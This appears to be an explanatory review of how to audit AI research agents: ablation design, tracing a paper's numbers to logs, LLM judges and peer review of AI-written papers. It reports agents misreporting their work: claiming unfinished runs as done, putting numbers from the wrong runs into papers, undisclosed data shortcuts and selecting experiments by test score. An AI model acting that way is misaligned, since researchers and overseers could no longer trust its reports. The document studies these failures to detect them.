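Lu and colleagues think the program resembles a mixture of experts, a common design in large language models in which several subnetworks specialise and another network weights their outputs. They accept that such a system might learn to separate global from local features, as the paper claims, and the weights did change during denoising. But they say the claim needs "more rigorous investigation". Using two branches instead of one also roughly doubles the number of parameters, which may explain some of the gain. Sakana AI concedes that the paper's interpretation of its success is "slightly unconvincing".

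The AI Scientist's own results already raised doubts about the adaptive weighting:

| Version (lower error is better) | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Crescents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with one network | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Two branches, equal weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Two branches, learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| Run to analyse the learned weights | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
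| Final version, improved weight network | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

On the dinosaur, where the paper reports its largest gain, equal weights did better than every version with learned weights. The learned weights helped on the circle and the line, where equal weights were worse than the baseline. The paper's ablation section describes the equal-weight results as mixed and the improvement from learned weights as more consistent, but it doesn't mention that learned weights did worse on the dinosaur. On the crescents, the final version was worse than the baseline, but the paper reports this as a 3.3% improvement.

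The gain on the dinosaur may also be chance. The paper describes the weight-analysis run as a study of how the learned weights behave and mentions no change to the model. If the model was the same as in the earlier run with learned weights, chance alone raised its error from 0.871 to 1.034, a larger difference than the claimed gain of 0.127.

### Removing a component and adding one

A researcher can run an ablation by removing a component from the finished system and seeing how far the score falls, or by adding a component to the baseline and seeing how far it rises.

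In an invented example, an agent adds an attention layer to an image classifier. While setting up the run, it also switches on data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). It reports a 2.0-point gain and credits the attention layer.

| Version in the invented example | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0 |
| Augmentation alone (A) | 71.8 |
| Attention layer alone (B) | 70.2 |
| Both | 72.0 |

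Adding augmentation to the baseline gains 1.8 points, and adding the attention layer gains 0.2. Removing either one from the finished system loses the same number of points that adding it gained. The total gain of 2.0 points is real, but the agent wrongly credited 1.8 of those points to the attention layer. Testing the finished system without the attention layer would have exposed the mistake.

Adding components to the baseline and removing them from the full system give the same answer here because the effects add up. The answers differ when components do overlapping work. Suppose that A and B both prevent overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere), and that either one is enough on its own. The baseline scores 70.0, while A alone, B alone and both together all score 72.0. If an ablation only removes one component at a time, the score never drops and both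 look useless, even though removing both would lose the entire gain. Adding each component separately to the baseline gains 2.0 points each time, and those gains sum to 4.0, twice the actual improvement.

One way to divide the credit is to average each component's gain over every order in which someone could add the components. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 2.0 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 1.0. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and the shares always add up to the total gain.

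The average doesn't tell a reader what would happen if they dropped a component. Three very different systems give the same shares:

| How A and B relate | A alone | B alone | Both | Average share of each | Loss if one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do the same job | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| They help independently | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Each needs the other | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

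Someone who wants a simpler system can drop either component in the top row, but dropping one in the bottom row would lose the whole gain. Publishing all the scores is therefore more useful than publishing only the averages. Averaging also divides the entire gain among the components, so if 0.6 of the 2.0 points came from a lucky seed, it credits those 0.6 points to the components too.

### Choosing which versions to test

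Three components give eight possible versions and ten give 1,024, and each version needs several seeds. Few projects can run them all. The draft table in *Act As a Real Researcher* covers four of the eight versions of its modules A, B and C, and only one of the six orders in which they could be added.

An agent has to choose its ablations well, and language models from 2025 were fairly poor at this. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested whether models could propose a paper's ablations from its method section or find missing ones in a full paper. The best system identified 45% of the original ablations on average, which was below human performance. Asking a model to reason step by step worked better than using an agent. Some proposals that didn't match the original ablations may still have been useful.

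A later version of The AI Scientist runs ablations as a separate stage, after it has built a baseline, tuned it and explored its main idea. In an example from *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the idea was a penalty to stop an image classifier from relying on colour. During the main stage, the system revised the penalty and also added a stronger network, weight decay, a learning-rate schedule and gradient clipping, each of which can affect accuracy on its own. The paper prints one of the ten ablations. It varies the strength of the misleading colour during training, so it can't separate the penalty's effect from those of the other four additions. A simpler way to do that would be to give the comparison method the same additions.

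### One component against the whole system

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight agents that an automated loop had improved. The loop had edited the harness (the software around the language model, including its instructions and tools) and left the model, GPT-5.4, unchanged. The researchers picked two groups of related changes from each improved agent and installed each group by itself on the original agent.

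Four of the eight cases used τ³-Banking, a benchmark of 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Every version attempted each task eight times. In the table, MiniSWE and Codex are the harnesses, and HyperAgents and AHE are the methods that improved them. The interaction is the full gain minus the sum of the two separate gains, so a negative number means the components achieve less together than their separate gains would suggest.

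| Agent | Original | A alone | B alone | Full system | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSWE, HyperAgents | 27.4% | 34.4% | 32.0% | 32.6% | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.2) |
| MiniSWE, AHE | 27.4% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.9) |
| Codex, HyperAgents | 30.3% | 37.2% | 36.5% | 36.9% | −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6) |
| Codex, AHE | 30.3% | 29.6% | 34.8% | 36.2% | +2.1 (−2.2 to 6.2) |

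In the MiniSWE agent improved by HyperAgents, component A lets the model call the bank's tools directly instead of typing shell commands, and component B gives it instructions for handling a customer's request. With only A, the agent scored 34.4%, against 32.6% for the full system. That difference is not enough to conclude that the instructions did harm.

The noise is too large to support that conclusion. The full system's score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across the eight passes, so the standard error of its average is about 1.5 points. If the version with A alone varied as much, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. The observed difference is only 1.8 points, or about 14 extra successes in 776 attempts. The 7.0 points that A gained over the original agent are more than three standard errors, which makes them much harder to explain by chance.

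The comparison therefore supports the claim that better access to the tools was enough to produce a gain about as large as the full system's. It doesn't show that the tools caused the whole gain, since the instructions alone gained 4.6 points. Averaging over the two orders in which the tools and instructions can be added attributes 3.8 of the 5.2 points to the tools and 1.4 to the instructions. Wang and colleagues treat the negative interaction as a sign that changes can interfere with each other. But components that do the same job also produce a negative interaction, even when neither harms the other.

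Isolating a component can also change it. The original agent had no structured tools, so before testing the instructions alone, Wang and colleagues had to rewrite them to use shell commands. The 32.0% score is for the rewritten instructions.

In six of the eight cases, the full system scored higher than either component alone. The most striking case is a Codex agent on Terminal-Bench, where the original scored 69.9%, the components alone 69.1% and 68.0%, and the full system 72.6%. The two components may each need the other, but the improvement could also come from another part of the full system, because the components tested in the Terminal-Bench cases were only selected parts of it. The gain of 2.7 points over the original is only about 1.6 standard errors.

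Even a reliable average gain can include losses on some tasks. The MiniSWE agent improved by HyperAgents solved 13 banking tasks that the original had failed on all eight attempts, but it failed every attempt at ten others that the original had solved at least once. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since an agent that solves a task once in eight attempts can easily fail it in the next eight. Wang and colleagues also ran the improvement process only once for each combination of method, harness and benchmark, so their results are stronger evidence about these particular agents than about the methods that produced them.

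### A known cause with an unknown mechanism

With enough seeds, an ablation shows how much removing a component changes the score for a particular system, dataset and budget. It doesn't show why the component helps, though an agent's report usually states a reason as fact.

*AIM* (2026) describes a research agent that manages a pool of ideas. The agent's Solution Auditor flags programs that don't match the idea they were meant to test. Without it, performance on a task about Flash Attention (a fast way of computing attention) fell from 90.5% to 87.6%. *AIM* attributes the drop to invalid or misattributed evidence spreading to later rounds. This is plausible, because an agent that credits the wrong idea will probably go on to develop it. But removing the auditor changed several things at once. Flagged programs stayed in the evidence for later ideas, the system stopped working out which idea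 a mismatched program had tested, and the final score ignored the flags. The 2.9-point drop doesn't show how much each change contributed.

A well-chosen control can rule out a particular explanation. To test whether any extra advice would have helped their agents, Wang and colleagues gave the original agents a generic reminder, such as to check the available tools and finish every requested item. With 15 of the 16 components, agents scored higher than with the matching reminder, which suggests that the components' specific content mattered. Only 11 components beat the original agent without a reminder, fewer than 15 because the reminder sometimes lowered the score.

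*Position* (Eulig, 2026) examined agents' explanations directly, but in particle physics rather than machine learning. The agents had a simulator of a light detector in ice and had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of their light. Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 attempts, five with each of four prompts. In four of the 20 attempts, the agent's result held up on its own data but its explanation of the physics did not.

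Three of these four agents measured how much of the light arrived in the first 20–25% of an event's duration. At 10 metres, this fraction averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separated them well. The agents attributed the difference to electrons producing a compact shower of particles and therefore a sharper initial burst of light. But muons had the sharper burst in the same data, with 37% of their light arriving within a nanosecond of the first photon, compared with 17% for electrons. The measure worked because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, including a few late ones that stretched the event's duration, so most of the light fell in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where the photon counts were about equal, the difference disappeared.

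Those three agents never calculated the one-nanosecond figure, so the contradiction was only in their raw data. The fourth agent's own table contradicted its explanation. The agent claimed that geometry spreads a muon's light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its table gave 6.73 for muons and 6.52 for electrons at 10 metres, where its explanation predicted the largest difference. The same agent had just checked a false claim that Eulig had planted in the prompt against the data and rejected it, but it evidently didn't test its own explanation the same way.

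The study is too small to show how often this happens, as Eulig acknowledges. It used one simulator, and Eulig alone judged the explanations. The failures also depended on the prompt. They occurred in three in five attempts when the task was open-ended and in none when the prompt supplied the correct formula. Two Gemini models failed in three of eight additional attempts. No agent in the study was trying to improve a machine-learning method, so the rates may not apply to machine-learning research agents.

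Eulig's proposed check should carry over more easily. Someone turns the agent's explanation into a prediction about conditions that the agent didn't use to support it, then tests that prediction. This exposed four of the seven wrong explanations, but detecting the other three required someone who already knew a better measure. Eulig designed the checks after judging the attempts, so they still need to be tested on new attempts. Passing doesn't prove an explanation right, because a wrong explanation can make correct predictions.

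The dual-scale paper illustrates this last problem. If the local branch helps by capturing fine detail, the gain should be large on the dinosaur and small on a straight line. The reported gains are 12.8% on the dinosaur and 5.0% on the line, which roughly fits. But a bigger network would probably also help most with the most complicated shape, so these results don't show whether the gains came from the local branch capturing fine detail or from the network being bigger.

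A better test gives both branches the original coordinates. Most of the gain should then disappear if it came from upscaling, but remain if it came from a mixture of experts or a bigger network. Testing a single network with as many parameters as both branches combined would help to distinguish between those last two causes. The baseline trained in about 37 seconds and the final version in about 75. If the two new versions took as long as the final one, training all four on the dinosaur 20 times each would take about an hour and a half.

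## Do the numbers in an agent's report belong to the experiments it describes?

The main numbers in the dual-scale paper matched the logs, so Lu and colleagues could go straight to asking what had caused the gain. Many agent-written papers report numbers that don't match their logs. An ablation table is unreliable if one of its rows contains a score from a different run, and copying the wrong line from a results file can create a false gain or hide a real one.

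### Fifteen problems from working scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that checks whether a report's numbers come from the experiments it describes before giving any credit for scientific merit. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 of the resulting open problems, producing 135 submissions. For each problem, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs. The agents had internet access and no time limit.

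GPT-6 Astra judged the submissions. Its integrity check has about 18 criteria per submission, such as whether the reported numbers trace to recorded outputs and whether the code does what the paper describes. The agents' task instructions described these requirements. The judge graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three gradings found that it was. A submission had to meet every criterion to pass.

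Only 21 of the 135 submissions (16%) passed:

| Agent | Submissions that passed, out of 15 | Integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

A paper fails if it misses even one of the 18 criteria, so the pass rates are lower than the shares of criteria met. The six agents that never passed still met more than half of the criteria. Sol met slightly fewer criteria than Opus 5.5 but passed more often, because its failures were concentrated in fewer papers. No submission both passed and met the scientists' own conditions for a successful follow-up.

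GPT-6 Astra was therefore both the judge and the agent with the best results. Language models sometimes prefer their own output, so its lead needs support from a check that doesn't depend on Astra's judgement.

The rates may also not apply to research on machine-learning methods. The problems come from quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and similar fields, including some machine learning for scientific data. In about half of them, the agent has to do something other than improve a score, such as find where a method fails or test whether a hypothesis is true. An agent that tunes a training program against a single fixed metric has fewer numbers to keep track of.

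Submissions that failed took longer than those that passed, with a median of 9.2 hours against 2.3. This relationship disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues adjusted for the agent and the task, because the slower agents were also less reliable.

### How papers drift away from the work

Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through all 540 of the released judgments to find out which criteria the agents had failed:

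| What the criterion checks | Share failed |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| The paper discloses what stayed fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about which work was carried out are true | 26% |
| The baseline is reported honestly | 8% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
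| Results are computed, not typed into the code | 1% |

These are shares of the individual criteria of each kind, not of papers. Lee and colleagues found that 90 of the 135 submissions had a mismatch with the code, 85 had numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 had false claims of completed work.

Many of the mismatches are small. One paper claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the data) when the logs show 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Neither error would usually change a conclusion. A third paper described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. That error is much more serious, like the missing methods in MLR-Bench, but all three count as failures.

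The 5% figure for selective reporting is weak evidence that agents rarely do it, because the judge can detect a discarded run only if the agent left a record of it.

The agents' transcripts show how a paper can stop matching the work it describes without any sign that the agent planned to deceive. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan, so the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues found that the agent had accepted too weak a check of its own work in 58 of the 64 submissions they inspected.

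In one project, GLM 5.3 wrote that it had run all four reference configurations when the first was still running. That run later gave the wrong answer. In another, it noticed that a results file contained only the last seed's values, because each seed had overwritten the one before. In a third, it realised that it had quoted numbers from memory of an earlier version, and later that it had read an out-of-date file. If it had missed these last three mistakes, its papers could have contained real numbers from the wrong runs.

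### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed criterion doesn't show whether a number came from the wrong run or from no run at all. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' hand labels for 256 numbers from 18 submissions help to distinguish the two cases. Of these numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors instead of results, and 158 were traceable, meaning that a results file gave the same value for the quantity the paper described. The remaining 53 were unsupported. The files contained 47 of them as values for something other than what the paper described, and the annotators could not find the other six.

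The sample deliberately over-represented numbers that an automatic checker had already accepted. Weighting to correct for this lowers the share of unsupported numbers that belonged to something else from 89% to 81%. The weighted results also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all numbers in these papers lacked proper support.

The 47 cases fall into a few recurring patterns:

| Reported in the paper | What the files contain |
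|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different ablation run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline's fidelity |
| An average over three seeds | The value for one seed, or a different kind of error |
| An error of 0.144 for the control | The error of a different version of the model |
| 1.57 times as many quantum gates | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
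| A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A configuration setting |

The error in the second row is the most serious for an improvement claim. Fidelity measures how close a quantum state is to the intended one, with 1 as a perfect match. The paper gave the baseline's fidelity as the new method's, so that figure provides no evidence about the new method.

Some of the six missing numbers were quoted from earlier literature, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing without saving them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not confirm from the files that any of the six was invented.

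However, the split of 47 to 6 is weaker evidence against fabrication than it looks, because a false number can match something in the files by accident. The gate count in the table probably did, since an agent is unlikely to have copied it from a timer. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues raised the last decimal place of reported numbers by seven units, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files. Most invented numbers would probably match something too, and the annotators would then have labelled them as belonging to something else. At that rate, about 47 of the 53 numbers would have had a match even if the agents had invented them all.

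The kind of match is better evidence. If the paper and the baseline's results file give the same value for a quantity to four decimal places, a mix-up is much more likely than a coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that only a few of the numbers matched unrelated lines such as timers, but give no count. Misattribution is probably still the more common error in this sample, though 81% may be too high.

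The labels are fairly reliable. Two annotators, both members of the research team, independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.89, but it was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels after a review against the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all to "wrong source". The original labels may therefore have been slightly too favourable to the agents.

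### Matching a number to its source

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for the reported value. In the two labelled samples, this test accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It can't catch misattributed numbers, because they are in the files by definition.

It also misses many invented numbers. Suppose an agent's files contain 5,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A made-up value with three decimal places has a 99% chance of matching at least one of them. With four decimal places, the chance is about 39%.

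Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the paper's description of the number with the file's. It uses no language model and always gives the same result for the same files.

1. The checker extracts the numbers from the paper, leaving out whole numbers and those with only one significant digit. It records the words around each one, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
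2. It collects every value in the files that the agent's programs wrote, along with the labels attached to it. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number that appears there may never have come from an experiment.
3. It looks for values that round to the reported number. It also converts percentages, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804. It sets aside matches in bulk data, such as very long tables, because a summary result rarely comes from there.
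4. It scores how well the words in the paper match the labels in the file.
5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers placed in the same sentence. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759.
6. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words in the file's labels, the score is

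s = (words in both C and E) / √((words in C or E) × (words in C)).

In an invented example, the sentence has 10 relevant words, the label has 5, and they share 3. Together they contain 12 different words, so the score is 3 / √(12 × 10), or 0.27. Long, general labels score lower because they add many words that the sentence doesn't contain.

The decoys guard against misleading matches in files that contain many similar values with similar labels. If the decoy 0.8751 matches an entry in such a file as well as the reported 0.8749 does, then finding 0.8749 there is weak evidence of where it came from.

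An example from the labelled sample shows how the checker differs from a simple search. One paper reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The checker found two matching values. The better match, 0.87487 with the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, and the checker certified the number. The annotators also judged it traceable.

The other paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a network that converts its input into a more useful form. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12, so the checker did not certify it. The annotators agreed that the number belonged to something else. Slightly different wording might have raised the score above the threshold.

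The annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers traceable, or 92% (95% interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the scoring threshold and the decoy rule before they labelled any numbers, so they couldn't have tuned either one to the labels. In the submissions they set aside until the end, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

Nearly all of the checker's accuracy on these labels came from comparing the words. The decoy test did not improve that accuracy, but it reduced the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified, from 18.9% to 1.3%. It therefore mainly protects against invented numbers that happen to match a file.

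*NumTrace* (2026), a similar audit for AI agents that write financial reports, compares more specific information than shared words. It records the company, concept, period, unit and scope that a report gives for a number, and the same details for the source figure. If a report gave last year's revenue as this year's, the value would match but the period would not.

The checker could certify numbers from bad experiments, such as the simulated results in MLR-Bench or the best-of-many scores in InnovationEval. FabScore, a tool by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, goes further by having a coding agent read and run the code behind each number, so it might detect simulated data.

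### Numbers the checker does not certify

The checker certified only 23% of the numbers in the final test sample, after weighting. It did not certify about two-thirds of those that the annotators considered traceable. Of the 31 numbers it left uncertified in that sample, 19 were traceable, as were 61 of 95 in the earlier sample. A reader who treated uncertified numbers as false would therefore be wrong in most cases.

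Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13 of them, the checker found the right source but scored it slightly too low, usually because the sentence reported several results and contained many unrelated words. For another six, some decoys matched just as well as the true source. For the remaining 18, a different value in the files scored higher than the true source, often because the source had a vague label. Clearer labels would help with some of these, but a number isn't wrong just because the checker fails to recognise its source.

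The checker provides evidence about Astra's lead that doesn't depend on Astra's own judgement. On 99 of the submissions, which contain 14,577 numbers, it certified an average of 76% of Astra's numbers and 63% of Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. It found traceable numbers about as often for Sol as for the other agents combined, so file formatting probably doesn't explain the gap.

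The figure for Astra comes from only four papers, with 113 numbers in total, because the checker could not process many of the largest submissions. Astra reported about 28 eligible numbers per paper, while Claude Opus 5 reported about 236. A single mistake fails the integrity check, so an agent that reports fewer numbers has fewer chances to fail. This can't explain the whole gap, since a larger share of Astra's numbers were also certified.

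The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5 about as highly as Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it therefore looked mainly at the headline results, and that Opus 5.5 reports those correctly but is careless with the rest. They read 14 of the model's uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable and that the model had apparently calculated others while writing. Fourteen numbers are too few to test the hypothesis.

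### Asking a language model instead

A language model might recognise sources that the checker misses, since it can understand a sentence instead of only counting shared words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same labelling guide as the annotators, the text around each number and the three best matches from the files. They compared it with the other methods on 129 numbers that they had not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable:

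| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable numbers among them | Share of the 94 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Checker and language model agree | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The language model found nearly every traceable number, but it also accepted more unsupported numbers than the checker did. Of the 53 unsupported numbers among the 211 labelled results, the model accepted 19 and the checker accepted seven. All 19 were real values that belonged to something other than the reported result.

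The language model accepted 19 unsupported numbers and the checker accepted seven, but the language model also accepted about twice as many numbers in total. About 11% of the numbers it accepted were unsupported, compared with 8% for the checker. The checker's advantage is therefore smaller for a reader deciding how far to trust an accepted number than for one trying to keep misattributed numbers out.

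Using the checker and the language model together works better than using either alone. When both labeled a number traceable, the label was correct 51 times out of 52. When the language model labeled a number traceable but the checker didn't certify it, the label was correct about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which numbers a person should check first, but about one in five of the numbers with that label would still be unsupported. The language model also depended on the checker's search, because it was given only the three matches the search supplied.

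### A more lenient judge

The figure of 21 passes also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the benchmark's official instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Opus passed seven submissions that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed. Both judges were very consistent when they graded the same submission again, so random variation explains little of the difference. The sample included extra submissions that had passed the first time, so 12 of 30 is not an estimate of the pass rate for the whole benchmark.

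Both judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order:

| Agents | Criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The open-weight models here, which anyone can download, are DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. A Claude model rated OpenAI's agents the cleanest, so Astra's bias toward its own work is less likely to explain their lead.

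Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, whose failure rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. This could be favouritism, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. OpenAI's agents had few failures to begin with, and their rate fell by a larger proportion. Opus graded most of the 30 submissions only once, and it ran in different software with different access to the files, so the leniency may not be entirely due to the model itself.

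It is also unclear which judge is more accurate. Lee and colleagues compared the official judge with the scientists who had proposed the problems, and it agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had met its research goal. But they did not ask the scientists to compare a paper's numbers with its logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not have a person settle the 438 criteria on which the two judges disagreed.

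## Can reviewers catch these errors from the paper alone?

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed about many submissions even though both could open the agents' code and logs. Conference reviewers usually rely on the paper alone, since few have time to inspect or run the code. In 2025 Sakana AI tested how such reviewers would judge papers written by the second version of The AI Scientist, and the system's developers also checked the code.

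### The workshop paper

Sakana AI submitted three AI-generated papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on negative and unexpected results at the ICLR conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that one paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and that its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold.

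The successful paper tests a way to help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The network reads arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and represents each symbol as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The AI Scientist added a penalty for large changes between successive embeddings. The penalty did not significantly improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, as The AI Scientist reported. Because the paper claims no improvement, its review scores are not direct evidence of whether reviewers can detect a false claim of improvement.

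Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. A network can answer a repeated expression from memory, which inflates its test score. The overlap also makes the negative result uncertain, because it could hide a real benefit. If 57% of the test expressions also appeared in training, and the penalty raised accuracy by 5 points on the new expressions only, the measured gain would be about 2.2 points, which is much easier to dismiss as noise.

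The description of the penalty was also misleading, because readers could think that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory of the sequence) instead of the embeddings. One of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues print describes the method this way. That reviewer gave the paper a 7 and was fairly confident. The other reviewer gave it a 6 and chose a confidence level meaning that they had quite likely misunderstood central parts. Neither reviewer mentions the overlap.

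Other faults were visible in the paper. One caption misinterpreted the validation loss, and one figure showed a network with attention clearly outperforming the standard one, contrary to the text. But the developers had to run more tests to explain a reported accuracy of 100%. It was that high mainly because the task was easy, and it fell significantly when they made the task harder.

### What acceptance shows

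The scores show that the paper was good enough for these reviewers at this workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The main ICLR conference accepted 32%, and Sakana AI's researchers judged that none of the three papers would have met its standard. Sakana AI had agreed to withdraw any successful paper, so the workshop organisers never made a final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

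People also chose which papers the reviewers saw. The system generated about 40 ideas, and Yamada and colleagues picked three. They ran each idea several times with different seeds and submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the papers, but the selection criteria included whether the code correctly implemented the idea. People had therefore already screened the papers for implementation errors, which are hard to detect from a paper alone. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one successful paper, not how often it would.

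Sakana AI disclosed its two rejections and submitted to no other venue. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that papers are now cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each weak paper independently had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

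Peer review is random enough to make this a serious problem. NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of those accepted.

### An automated reviewer

In The AI Scientist's automated reviewer, a language model writes five reviews of each paper, then takes the role of a senior reviewer and decides whether to accept it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* compares its decisions with those that ICLR actually made:

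| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because the model could not have seen those decisions in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on papers that the conference accepted and on papers that it rejected. Sakana AI concludes from similar averages that the automated reviewer matches human performance, but the errors are nearly opposite. Human reviewers rejected many papers that another committee accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of those that the conference rejected. A reviewer deciding at random would have accepted 50% of the rejected 2025 papers.

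Letting weak papers through is the more harmful error if the purpose is to stop false claims. A stricter threshold would let fewer through but would also reject more good papers. The comparison with human reviewers is approximate because the human figures come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, not the ICLR papers.

Even perfect agreement with a conference's decisions would not show that a reviewer can detect false results, since the conference's reviewers may have missed them. Sakana AI used the automated reviewer to score papers written with successive language models and found that papers written with newer models got higher scores. Better experiments or clearer writing could explain this. The scores don't show whether the newer models make fewer mistakes in their code.

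### Four faults and two sets of evidence

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the paper. They first tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, using test data in training, choosing flattering metrics, and selecting results by their test scores. To avoid tasks the models might have seen before, Luo and colleagues invented one in which a program learns whether a row of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule.

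Neither agent trained on the test data. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the agents chose metrics to make their results look better, although the choice sometimes depended on which metric the instructions listed first. Similarly, Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82% of cases. The AI Scientist chose 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels when its instructions included the best known score on each benchmark, compared with 18% when they did not.

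The test for leaked data exposed a different fault. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so no valid method could be expected to score above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist nevertheless reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had often used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels would see only an excellent score.

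Luo and colleagues tested whether agents choose experiments by their test scores. They gave each agent's selection program five finished experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist's program chose that experiment in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0% before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Reviewers can't detect this selection from a paper that describes only the chosen experiment.

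Finally, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited 200 projects for each fault, half of which had it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
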